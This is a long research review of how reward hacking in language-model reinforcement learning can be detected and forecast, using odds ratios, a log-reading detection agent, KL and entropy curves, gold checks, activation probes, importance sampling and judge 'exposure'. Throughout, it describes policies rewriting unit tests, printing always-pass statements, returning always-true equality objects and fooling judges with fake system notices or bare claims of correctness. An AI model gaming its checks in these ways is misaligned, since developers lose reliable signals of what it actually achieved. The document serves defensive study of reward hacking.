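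The evidence is weak because each dataset has only three points. Three points can fall in six possible orders, so the predicted order would occur by chance one time in six. It occurred in both datasets, but self-praise had the lowest ratio and the latest onset in each, so the second dataset is not a fully independent test. Some of the differences between ratios are also within the variation of the measurement. For the VerInstruct format run, the ratio was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60, a larger change than the difference between tone and words on HealthBench.

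Wang and colleagues say that the relationship also holds when they change the size of the bonus, but their results don't establish this. They tested bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 on only one bias per dataset, so at each bonus size we can only compare datasets. With bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, the setting with the higher ratio had the later onset, whereas the relationship predicts an earlier one. Within a single setting, the ratios don't correspond neatly to the onsets either.

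Changing the bonus may also move the measured onset without changing the policy's behaviour. A gap of 0.08 means 27% of rollouts get the bonus if it is 0.3, but only 8% if it is 1.0. If Wang and colleagues kept the same gap thresholds, a larger bonus would by itself make the measured onset earlier. This could explain the format runs on VerInstruct, where onset moved from step 316 to step 262 as the bonus grew, although prevalence reached 20% at about step 170 in every run.

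A more practical obstacle to using the ratio in a proxy run is that developers must know which feature to look for in order to compute it. The ratio could help them decide which suspected biases to fix first, but it can't find ones they don't suspect. It also leaves out how common the feature is, so a feature in one answer out of 10,000 can have a ratio of 1 and still take a very long time to spread.

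### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent for developers who don't know the bias. It is a language-model agent that looks for hacking in a run's log, which contains the rubrics and each rollout's step number, prompt, answer and training reward. The agent has no access to the clean scores, the bonus or the text-matching rules.

The agent can read samples from any step, compute statistics, write and run Python code, and keep notes on its hypotheses. It typically starts by comparing early answers with late ones. Suppose the late answers all end by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more. The agent then measures how common this is at several steps, narrows the range where it rises, and reads high-scoring answers there. It reports an onset step with its evidence, or ends without an alert if no hypothesis holds up.

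Without enough narrowing, the agent can date the onset too late. In a development run with a different underlying model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct run with planted words. It correctly concluded that the policy was hacking, but it put the onset at step 631, the last checkpoint, instead of around step 116.

Wang and colleagues compared the agent with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which got the same logs and could write its own analysis scripts. They also tested a simple monitor that reads three answers, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately. The errors below are distances from the reference onset, added up over the six hacked runs:

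| Detector | Total error in steps | Runs missed | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 0 | $0.46 |
| Simple monitor | 217, over three runs | 3 | $0.003 |

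The detection agent was off by 20 steps on average, and 82 of its 120 total steps of error came from the slow VerInstruct format run, where its answer still fell inside the reference interval. Single large misses also account for much of the error elsewhere in the table. Claude Code with Opus was 180 steps early on the format run and 94 steps off on the other five runs combined. The fairest comparison is between the two rows that use Qwen3.5-plus, where the specialised tools and search procedure reduced the error by about 40%. The simple monitor did no better with access to the training reward. It again missed three runs, and its error on the others grew to 300 steps.

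The agent is cheap to run mostly because its model is cheap. It used about 1.7 million tokens per run, more than the 1.3 million used by Claude Code with Opus. At any of these prices, reading a log costs very little compared with the training experiments, which took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

The agent was better at finding the step at which hacking began than at naming the cause. With Qwen3.5-plus, it described the planted words on HealthBench as length inflation, although it cited the "feel free" closing as evidence. A second version, built on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench within one step of the reference but called it a format template, a label that would have led a developer who relied on it to fix the wrong problem in the reward.

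A larger gap in the evaluation is that all six test runs contained hacking. Wang and colleagues left out their two unhacked runs, so the agent's false alarm rate is unknown. The agent also needs a log that continues well past onset, because it recognises a shortcut by comparing late answers with early ones. It is therefore less useful for stopping a full run in time than for examining a finished proxy run.

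### Onset varies between runs

Even with a fixed definition and identical settings, repeated runs begin hacking at different steps. Each run has a random seed, a number that determines which rollouts the policy samples, so when hacks are rare, chance affects how early they appear. In the `run_tests()` environment, Qwen3-4B at first attempts a hack only once every four or five steps. If attempts are independent, about one run in ten would have none in its first 10 steps, and about one in five would have one in its first step. Because hacking reinforces itself, a late start can delay its later growth.

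Deng and colleagues define their target as the distribution of onset steps for a recipe, and they ran each of eight recipes with 10 seeds. When they used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five, the error averaged 24% and was 45% for one recipe. Seeds may matter less when hacks are common from the start. Lyu and colleagues ran each of three set-ups twice. All three started with about three to five rewarded hacks per step, and the two onsets for each set-up were at most 10 steps apart.

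Each of CHERRL's intervals comes from a single run and shows how far onset moves when the thresholds change, so the intervals do not capture variation between runs. If CHERRL runs varied as much as those of Deng and colleagues, a second seed could easily reverse the order of the HealthBench onsets at steps 68 and 91, though not of those at steps 91 and 460.

A median is also a poor guide to when a developer should stop training, because half of all runs will have started hacking by then. Deng and colleagues also predict the 20th percentile, the step by which only a fifth of runs have reached onset. Their scoring penalises a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early by the same amount.

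Some runs end before reaching onset. Suppose that three of five 300-step runs reach onset, at steps 120, 180 and 240. Leaving out the other two gives a mean of 180, which is too early because it ignores the runs that went longest without hacking. Deng and colleagues set the onset of such runs to the final step, which raises the mean to 228. This is still too early, since those two runs would reach onset after step 300, if at all. The median is 240 whatever happens after step 300, so it is the safer summary as long as more than half of the runs reach onset.

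If most runs never start hacking, the median onset is just the length of the run. On one of Deng and colleagues' recipes, which uses a lower learning rate, their forecasting tool and the prediction from five real runs both have an error of exactly zero, probably because the median was the final step in every case. The tool's average error is 11.3% over all eight recipes and 12.9% without this one.

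Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a study, can include runs that never hack without inventing an onset for them. It treats such a run as censored, meaning that its onset is known only to be later than its last step. Lyu and colleagues use a Cox model, a type of survival analysis that estimates how a measured quantity changes the chance of onset at each step among runs that haven't reached it yet. A run without hacking therefore contributes data for every step it lasted. They also censor each hacking pattern when another takes over first, because the dominant pattern crowds out the rest.

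The two unhacked CHERRL settings are censored in the same way. They could have further tested the odds ratio, but Wang and colleagues don't report it for either setting. A low ratio would have fit their account, while a ratio near 1 would have shown that a feature can be as common in good answers as in bad ones and still go unexploited for the whole run.

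## Which signals come before hacking and which only accompany it

A signal leads if it moves before the onset of hacking, coincides if it moves together with the hack rate, and lags if it moves only after hacks have become common. The label depends on the onset rule, because the half-of-rollouts rule puts onset later than the 5-point rule does.

A signal that appears only after hacking begins can still be useful in a small proxy run, because developers can continue that run far past onset before starting the full run. If the small run ends before onset, they need a leading signal to distinguish it from a run in which hacking would never have occurred. In both cases, the signal must not change in runs without hacking. Checking this requires control runs, which many experiments lack.

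| Signal | Why hacking should move it | What else moves it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the starting policy | The policy must change to hack more often | All learning, including honest learning | Coincident at best |
| Entropy, the spread of the policy's next-token probabilities | One trick replaces a variety of answers | Growing confidence in honest answers, unstable training | Lagging |
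| Reward spread within a group | Accepted hacks appear among rejected answers, then fill the group | Any change in the share of accepted answers | Rises with hacking, falls late |
| Output length | The loophole favours long or short answers | Unstable training, the way the loss averages over tokens | Depends on the loophole |
| Gap between training reward and gold check | Each hack widens it | A stricter gold check | Mostly coincident |
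| Failed hacking attempts | The policy tries a hack before it can carry it out | A weak model's clumsy edits | Leading in one set of runs |
| Activation scores | Hacked answers differ inside the network | Visible features of those answers | Mostly coincident |
| Importance-sampling trend | Openings that lead to hacks become more likely | A few heavily weighted samples | Leading in one fine-tuning test |

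### Training curves

Training programs already log KL, entropy, reward and output length, so using them as warnings would require no extra logging. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's handbook of runs on one or a few GPUs, claims that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. Verma recommends watching entropy, the mean and standard deviation of the reward, KL, the gradient norm (the size of the update before any clipping) and the rate of badly formatted outputs. The suggested alarms include entropy below 0.10 for about 10 steps and KL above about 0.5.

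This claim is about reward curves that break, and successful hacking doesn't break them. In one of Verma's own runs, reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The panels best fit failures caused by instability, such as a policy that narrows to a single answer or groups in which every rollout gets the same score. The handbook does have an entry for repetition hacking, where the policy exploits a badly shaped reward by producing loops and nonsense. Its signs are a flat or rising reward, rising KL and a falling score from an independent judge, and Verma writes that only the judge reveals the divergence.

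The chapter with the 30-to-100-step claim doesn't list runs with their lead times or count false alarms, and Verma calls the thresholds starting points. Verma has watched many runs fail, and the chapter's advice about instability is reasonable, but it is very weak evidence that the same panels forecast hacking.

The curves don't always move the same way, even for instability. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes the collapse of a 30-billion-parameter coding agent over 29 steps. Training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 and held-out reward from 0.230 to 0.014, so the agent was not hacking. Its entropy rose from 0.134 to 0.230, whereas Verma's alarm triggers when entropy falls. The number of turns per task dropped from 9 to 1 between steps 17 and 25, and KL reached 150 times its initial level. One of the proposed alarms, which measures agreement between the rollout and training software, crossed its threshold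 eight steps before the developers stopped the run.

Low entropy can stall training without any hacking. A policy with very low entropy writes nearly identical answers to a prompt, so the answers all get the same reward and GRPO has nothing to reinforce (*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, 2026). *Predictable GRPO* (2026) describes an entropy drop as comparatively harmless once the reward has levelled off. It calls an earlier drop dangerous because the paper's formula for the training curve stops applying, which has no direct connection to hacking.

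Hacking can also cause the variety of an agent's actions to collapse. In *Learning to Present* (2026), a slide-making agent had access to a review tool that always reported success, and each successful step earned a bonus of 0.01. The agent ended up calling the tool repeatedly. A developer tracking the variety of its actions would have noticed the hack only as it displaced the agent's other actions.

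The reward spread is easier to work out, because for rewards of 0 and 1 it follows from the share of accepted answers. If the reward source accepts a share $p$ of the policy's answers to a prompt, the expected variance within a group of $g$ rollouts is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

When a policy can't solve a prompt honestly and samples answers in groups of eight, the average variance of reward within a group is zero before any hacks, 0.04 when 5% of answers are successful hacks, 0.22 when half are, and zero again when all are. The variance would change in the same way if the policy were learning to solve the prompt honestly. For a single prompt, the variance therefore gives no information beyond the average reward, and neither can distinguish hacking from honest progress.

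*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows that a loss of reward spread can be a misleading sign of hacking. The experiment trained the same starting model for 150 steps against several flawed verifiers. One accepted any answer with the right decision word, which every rollout already had, so the training reward reached 1.000 almost at once and the advantages vanished. Under another, the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the verifier reported 0.940 at the end. Training on an exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871. An alarm for zero spread would have flagged the first verifier, which taught the policy nothing, while the second did more harm and still reported a high average reward.

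### Why KL can stay small while hacking takes over

KL is the strongest candidate among the curves for a hacking signal, since a policy can't start hacking without changing. But as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey, KL adds up changes in token probabilities regardless of their meaning. It can show how far a policy has moved, but not whether it moved towards honest answers or hacks.

The distance can also be short. Suppose that the starting policy hacks with probability $p$ and the trained one with probability $h$. The KL divergence over whole answers must then be at least

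$$h\log\frac{h}{p} + (1-h)\log\frac{1-h}{1-p}$$

and a policy reaches this minimum if it changes nothing except how often it hacks. In the `run_tests()` environment, Qwen3-4B began with $p = 0.0009$. Raising its hack rate to 5% needs a KL of only about 0.15, and raising it to 50% needs about 2.8. For comparison, best-of-1,000 sampling comes to 5.9. Real policies drift in other ways too, so their KL will be higher than the minimum, but the additional drift makes it even harder to see the part that comes from hacking.

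*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports a run in which performance collapsed even though the KL was small, at 1.35. Over 400 steps of training against a frozen reward, the training reward rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The gold score, measured by executing the outputs, peaked at 0.617 and then fell to 0.063 as the policy settled on answers of about 17 tokens. The experiment also tested a separate, preregistered drift statistic in a version that kept refitting the reward. The statistic was supposed to rank the refits by the gap between training reward and gold score, but its rank correlation with that gap was only 0.06.

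How useful KL is as a warning also depends on which model it is measured from. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a policy in rounds and measured KL from the end of the previous round. Over the first four rounds, the final KL fell from 0.310 to 0.066 while the training reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66, yet performance on outside tasks had collapsed by the fourth round. Entropy was also a weak signal, ending that round at 1.17 after 1.20 and 1.28 in the previous two. Measuring KL from the original model would at least have captured the total change across rounds.

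Output length depends even more on the particular loophole. The 17-token answers above are one extreme, while in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which trained a legal reasoning model, many answers ran to the length limit. Over the second half of that training, the average training reward was 1.02 and the true reward was 0.03. Length also changes for reasons other than a flawed reward. The collapsing agent's responses in *LEGO-RL* shrank to a fifth of their length, and Verma describes policies that write longer and longer correct answers because of how the loss averages over tokens. Length is worth plotting because it takes no extra work and developers can use sudden changes to choose which rollouts to read, but they still need to read them.

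### Gold checks in Countdown-Code

A gold check measures hacking more directly, and *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment where this check is exact and takes almost no compute. The policy must combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It receives and returns two files, one with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and the other with the test. The training reward depends mainly on whether the returned test passes, so the policy can cheat by rewriting the test to accept anything or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The gold check evaluates the answer against the original problem.

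A hack is a rollout that passes the returned test and fails the gold check. Honest solutions should almost always pass both, so the gap between the two pass rates is very nearly the hack rate. The gap therefore can't move before hacks appear, which makes it a coincident signal by construction, like the reward gap in Wang and colleagues' CHERRL.

Khalifa and colleagues found that true reward (the gold score) did not level off or fall before cheating began in their runs. It levelled off as cheating began in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and dropped as cheating began in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A plateau alone is ambiguous, because true reward also levels off in a run without cheating once the policy has learned what it can, but it becomes a warning when the training reward keeps rising.

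The hack rate before reinforcement learning did not show which models would learn to hack. Only two of eight models learned to hack when reinforcement learning began without prior fine-tuning. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test, about 1.2% of which were hacks. After this fine-tuning, every model still had a hack rate near zero. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the susceptible models had begun to exploit the test, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with a hack rate above 96%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout, although it was fine-tuned on the same data.

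In a separate comparison, three smaller models were each fine-tuned on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. For all three models, the version trained on 5% hacks was the slowest to start hacking. The fine-tuning data therefore contained a warning sign that a quick look at the starting policy's answers would have missed.

The models also hacked in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without the fine-tuning changed only the target. A detector that looked only for edits to the test file would have reported a hack rate of zero for the 3B model, which hacked in 60% of its answers. Comparing both the test and target files with the originals catches both hacks.

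In one experiment, the gold score began to fall before hacking took over. Beigi and colleagues' coding model reached a gold pass rate of 0.49 near step 100, and the rate then fell to 0.12 while the training pass rate climbed to 0.86. The gold score probably fell early because honest but only partly correct solutions, which already lower it, spread before open hacking. We shouldn't expect an early fall when a loophole has no such intermediate stage, as when the model rewrites a test.

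It also takes time to confirm that the gold score has started to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions and tested it on a separate benchmark. The gold score on that benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while a less trustworthy score on the same benchmark kept rising, to 72%. The gap between the two was already 29 points when the gold score peaked, and it grew to 44. A developer who took a large gap as proof of hacking would have stopped training while the model was still improving. Waiting for the gold score to fall would have required several more evaluations to rule out noise.

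*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to find the same turning point without outside graders, using a score computed from the policy itself. In all four of its runs, this score peaked within 100 steps of the peak in scores from a panel of reference judges. With weak verifiers, the training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it could not show when to stop. This is encouraging for tasks where a gold check is expensive, but a peak can be identified only after it has passed, and some of the runs above went from their first hacks to mostly hacks in fewer than 100 steps.

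### Failed attempts and the rebound

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found runs in which hacking started, stopped and started again. All of the signals above rest on the assumption that hacking grows once it starts.

They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct, with 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on medium and hard LeetCode problems, with write access to `run_tests()`. The reward formula, the batch size and the length of 200 steps were the same as in Deng and colleagues' standard run. Three phases followed:

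- **Steps 0 to 10.** Many rollouts rewrote the test function from the very first step. Most of these hacks failed, because the policy wrote real test cases into the function and its own solution couldn't pass them.
- **Steps 10 to 25.** The policy mostly gave up on rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems. It rarely succeeded.
- **From about step 25.** It went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that can't fail. Successful hacks soon dominated.

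The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models. After training, Phi-4-mini hacked on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%.

A proxy run stopped at step 20 would have covered a tenth of the training and looked clean, with few successful hacks throughout. Counting attempts as well would have been even more reassuring, because the policy would have seemed to try cheating and then learn not to. The training reward would have been low, as expected for a small model on hard problems.

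The failed attempts to rewrite the tests were still the best early sign. They showed that the policy would edit the tests without being prompted and only lacked an edit that worked. GRPO discouraged only the rewrites that failed, and only to the extent that other answers in the same group scored higher. When every answer failed equally, it didn't discourage them at all.

Whether hacking returned depended on how much honest reward was available. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. In both models, lower limits shortened the honest phase and led hacking to take over sooner.

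Developers should therefore log failed hacks separately from ordinary failures, and they shouldn't accept a clean result from a run with early hacking attempts and few honest solutions. Limiting honest reward might also serve as a stress test, since it makes hacking start earlier and would let a short run reach it. But this would make the proxy run harsher than the full run, so developers would have to treat any hack it produced as a possibility rather than a forecast.

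The step numbers don't transfer to other training setups. They come from one learning rate and one kind of loophole, and Wu and Tang chose models released before reinforcement learning of this kind became routine. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B made almost no hacking attempts at first, so a developer would have seen no early burst.

### Looking inside the policy

A policy's internal activations might reveal hacking that its outputs don't. Researchers often compare detectors by their AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

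Wu and Tang built their detector from 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to coding. In each pair, one sentence described taking a shortcut and the other described doing the job properly. They averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of sentence to get a direction, then projected each rollout's activations onto it to get a shortcut score. The score separated hacks from other rollouts with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57. The score also stayed flat in control runs without write access, which is good evidence that it responds to hacking and not just to training. But the score rose along with the hack rate, so it is a coincident signal.

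A score based on how much reasoning the policy needs also rises with hacking rather than before it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) cuts the reasoning short at various points and measures how early the policy can collect the reward, on the theory that a shortcut takes less reasoning. When a 3-billion-parameter model began exploiting a loophole, the score rose sharply at the same time as the reward. It fell slightly in a GRPO run without hacking.

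Activations may add nothing when a hack is visible in the answer. In a small GRPO test, an experimenter gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems and planted a bug in the checker so that it also accepted the answer obtained by ignoring the minus signs and adding all the numbers. The model never found the bug by itself. It began to hack after the experimenter printed that wrong answer in the prompt, added an example of copying it and made the problems longer. The hack rate then rose from 0 to 1 in about five steps.

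A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, detected these hacks with an AUC of 0.998. Checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was right every time, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. On the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the probe's AUC was 0.565, close to guessing.

The experimenter then tried to produce a hack that would justify the probe, by requiring several lines of working before the answer. The model learned to do the sums, and its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91, even though it could have invented the working and copied the number. These results come from single runs of one very small model, so they can't rule out that larger models would learn disguised hacks. The experiment also couldn't test whether the probe gives early warning across training steps, because the probe was trained on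 rollouts from a policy that was already hacking.

Papers on activations sometimes use "early" to mean early within a single answer rather than early in training. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found signs of hacking in the activations before the final output. That could help block a bad answer, but it doesn't show that the signs appear at an earlier training step than the hacks. Beigi and colleagues' score for how well the policy models its evaluator is a better candidate for a leading signal, because it rose before sustained hacking did.

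### Estimating hacks that are too rare to sample

If a policy hacks once in ten million answers, no practical number of samples will show it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to measure such rates with importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. The experimenter samples from a different distribution in which the event is common, then reduces each sample's weight according to how unlikely it was under the original distribution.

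Here the borrowed samples were the openings of reasoning traces. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on hacked solutions without any reasoning. This copy, the donor, still reasoned when asked to, and its reasoning now often led to a hack. The experimenters took the first few words of the donor's reasoning, made the subject model continue from there, and checked whether the result was a hack. The estimated hack rate over a set of problems $T$ is

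$$\hat p(E\mid T)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{i=1}^{m_t}E_t(x_i)\,\frac{p_n(y_i\mid t)}{q_n(y_i\mid t)}$$

where $m_t$ is the number of attempts at problem $t$, $y_i$ is an opening of $n$ words and $x_i$ is the subject's continuation. $E_t(x_i)$ is 1 for a successful hack and 0 otherwise, $p_n$ is the probability that the subject would have written the opening itself, and $q_n$ is the probability that the donor would.

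Suppose the donor writes a certain opening once in 100 attempts and the subject once in a million. Each hack that follows it then counts as one ten-thousandth of a hack. If 4% of the continuations are hacks, the opening implies a natural hack rate of about 4 in a million.

The method works well only if the openings lead to hacks and are ones the subject is reasonably likely to produce. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from the donor led to hacks 4.1% of the time. Openings from a fine-tuned model of another family did so almost as often, at 3.8%, but the subject was typically about three trillion times less likely to produce them. Openings that Claude wrote on request led to hacks only 0.5% of the time.

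EleutherAI tested the estimates on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as they fine-tuned it on coding hacks. They measured rates for types of hack that were not in the training data, and checked the estimates by sampling up to 64 ordinary answers per problem:

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.003 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
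| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |

Through checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. They became roughly right only when hacks were common enough to count directly, and then overshot to 1.4, which is impossible for a probability. The formula is correct on average, but that average depends on rare openings with enormous weights, and a sample that misses them gives an estimate that is far too low. A tiny estimate therefore doesn't prove that a run is safe.

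The trend in the estimates predicted hacking better. For each type of hack, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the hack rate would ever exceed 10%. The AUC was 0.90 at the earlier cutoff and 1.00 at the later one. The corresponding AUCs were 0.63 and 0.82 with openings from the unrelated model, and 0.27 and 0.52 with Claude's openings.

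These figures rest on 16 cases, 6 of which later exceeded the threshold. An AUC of 0.90 means that the slope ordered 54 of the 60 possible pairs correctly. Eight of the ten negatives came from models trained on unrelated material, so most of those pairs compare a model trained to hack with one that wasn't. Only two negatives came from the model trained on hacks, so only 12 pairs resemble what a developer would want to predict, namely which loophole a given run will find. EleutherAI raises the same objection, calling the prediction task unrealistically easy.

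Using fine-tuning is at least as serious a limit. Fine-tuning pushes the model towards the example hacks at every step, whether or not it would have produced them itself, so hacking tends to grow smoothly. Reinforcement learning can reward a hack only after the policy has sampled it. The estimate might stay flat for a hundred steps and then jump because of one lucky rollout, and a slope fitted to the flat part would not predict the jump. The problems also contained hints explaining how to carry out the hack, and building the donor required examples of the hacks. A developer could use the method to track a suspected loophole during a proxy run, but would need another way to find one that nobody suspects.

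The estimates were low because the donor's openings mention exploits from the start, and the subject rarely reached hacks that way early in training. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind ordinary hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". No such words appeared in the reasoning for three of the four hacks at checkpoint 6, 35 of 56 at checkpoint 15, and 17% of 192 at checkpoint 44. Most early hacks looked like accidents, in which ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that fooled the checker.

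A word search will miss some intentions that the model phrases differently, but the result still counts against relying on a policy's stated reasoning for the first signs of hacking. Beigi and colleagues give an example of the same progression. At step 40, their model submitted an object whose equality check always returns true and reasoned that this was a correct solution. By step 140, it submitted the same trick but wrote that the trick did not solve the problem. A monitor looking for admitted cheating would have flagged the answer at step 140 but missed the one at step 40, although training had rewarded the trick throughout.

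## Exposure: which loophole a policy will find first, and when

Failed attempts, activation scores and the other signals above come from a run that is already under way. Lyu and colleagues tried to predict before training which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. Training can strengthen a hack only if the policy writes it and the reward source accepts it, so they measured how often each happens. A hacking pattern's propensity, $p$, is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern. Its false-positive rate, $f$, is how often the reward source accepts such an answer as correct. If each training step has $N$ rollouts, the pattern's exposure is

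$$x = N\,p\,f$$

This is the number of rewarded hacks to expect per step at the start of training.

The fine-tuned judge accepts a lone "{" on 63% of problems. If the policy gives this answer 3% of the time, with 256 rollouts per step, the exposure is 256 × 0.03 × 0.63, or about 4.8. If the judge's base model grades instead, it accepts "{" on only 13% of problems, and the exposure falls to about 1.0. If the policy writes "{" only once in 10,000 answers, the exposure is 0.016 even with the fine-tuned judge, or one rewarded hack every 62 steps.

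### Fourteen patterns and seven judges

Lyu and colleagues used 14 patterns that earlier researchers had found to fool judges, including random characters, the words "Thought process:" alone, a fake system notice, and a bare claim that the answer is correct. To measure false-positive rates, they submitted a fixed string for each pattern to each of seven judges on 471 maths problems. The rates varied greatly between judges. xVerify-0.5B-I, a small model built for checking answers, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a far larger model from 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% but almost never accepted the other strings.

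The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely wrote these patterns on its own. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies so that each pattern appeared at each percentage once, which broke any natural link between what the policy writes and what a judge accepts. They then measured how often the fine-tuned policies wrote each pattern, using 4,000 samples, about 5% of the rollouts in one training run.

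The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four covered every combination of four core judges, hard or easy problems, and the three starting policies. Nine tested three further judges on hard problems, and three were controls without planted patterns. Under the 5-point rule, hacking took hold in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs, the highest propensity in only 2, and neither in 5.

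Across the 24 runs with the core judges, exposure separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones with an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone and 0.847 for propensity alone. The lead over the false-positive rate looks small because both measures easily rule out the many patterns that the judges almost never accepted. Choosing among the remaining loopholes is harder, and choosing by false-positive rate was right only half the time. As a predictor, the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers had an AUC of 0.379, which is worse than guessing. The more accurate of the two related judges in the example above was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while its base model was exploited in only one.

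The 12 successes start from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. They also don't show that a plain product is the right formula, because other weightings did equally well. Lyu and colleagues varied the weight on propensity from about half to 1.7 times the weight on the false-positive rate, on a logarithmic scale, and every version ranked all 12 correctly.

### Setting the two factors against each other

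Six further runs gave a cleaner test. Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns in each run, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure and one of its factors gave different predictions. Before training, they recorded the predicted pattern and a 90% window for its onset. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the two "{" runs and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct in the others.

| Predicted pattern | Exposure | Other pattern | Exposure | Predicted onset | Actual onset |
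|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 3.33 | Claim of a proof | 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| Claim of authority | 3.37 | Claim of a proof | 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 |
| "{" | 4.33 | "Thought process:" | 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
| "{" | 4.55 | "Thought process:" | 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 |
| Claim of a proof | 3.23 | Fake system notice | 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
| Claim of a proof | 3.66 | Fake system notice | 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 |

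The predicted pattern took hold first in every run. Predicting from the false-positive rate alone would have given the wrong pattern in the first four runs, and predicting from propensity alone would have done so in the last two. In those two, the policy wrote the fake notice more often, but the judge accepted the claimed proof 90% of the time and the fake notice only 30%.

The timing predictions were less impressive. All six onsets fell inside their predicted windows, but each window's upper end was about three and a half times its lower end. Every onset also came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. A developer could use such a forecast to distinguish an onset near step 50 from one near step 500, but not from one near step 80.

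### What happens after the first loophole

Developers who find a loophole will usually block it, so Lyu and colleagues simulated this in four more runs by rejecting one pattern with a fixed rule. Exposure, recalculated without the blocked pattern, correctly predicted the next pattern to take hold in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted it in none.

In the run where exposure failed, it had predicted the fake system notice. The judge accepted the notice on 30% of problems and accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the policy gained almost nothing by writing the notice.

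Blocking the pattern that had taken hold first in the original run delayed the onset of hacking by only 10 or 20 steps. Stopping a proxy run at the first hack and fixing that hack may therefore leave the full run almost as exposed as before. Developers would do better to run the proxy again after the fix.

A second loophole can also take over without anyone blocking the first. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. One of these later patterns had a starting exposure of only 0.89, and each had a higher false-positive rate than the pattern it replaced. Early in training, most answers in a group are failed honest attempts, so any accepted hack earns more reward than they do. Once the first hack fills the group, only answers that the judge accepts even more often can become more common. Exposure describes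 the starting policy, so it predicts the first hack well and later ones poorly. In another run, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate had disappeared from the policy's answers, and the first hack stayed in place.

### Why hacking took hold only on hard problems

Problems counted as hard if the original policy solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved them five to seven times. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, hacking took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse happened in none.

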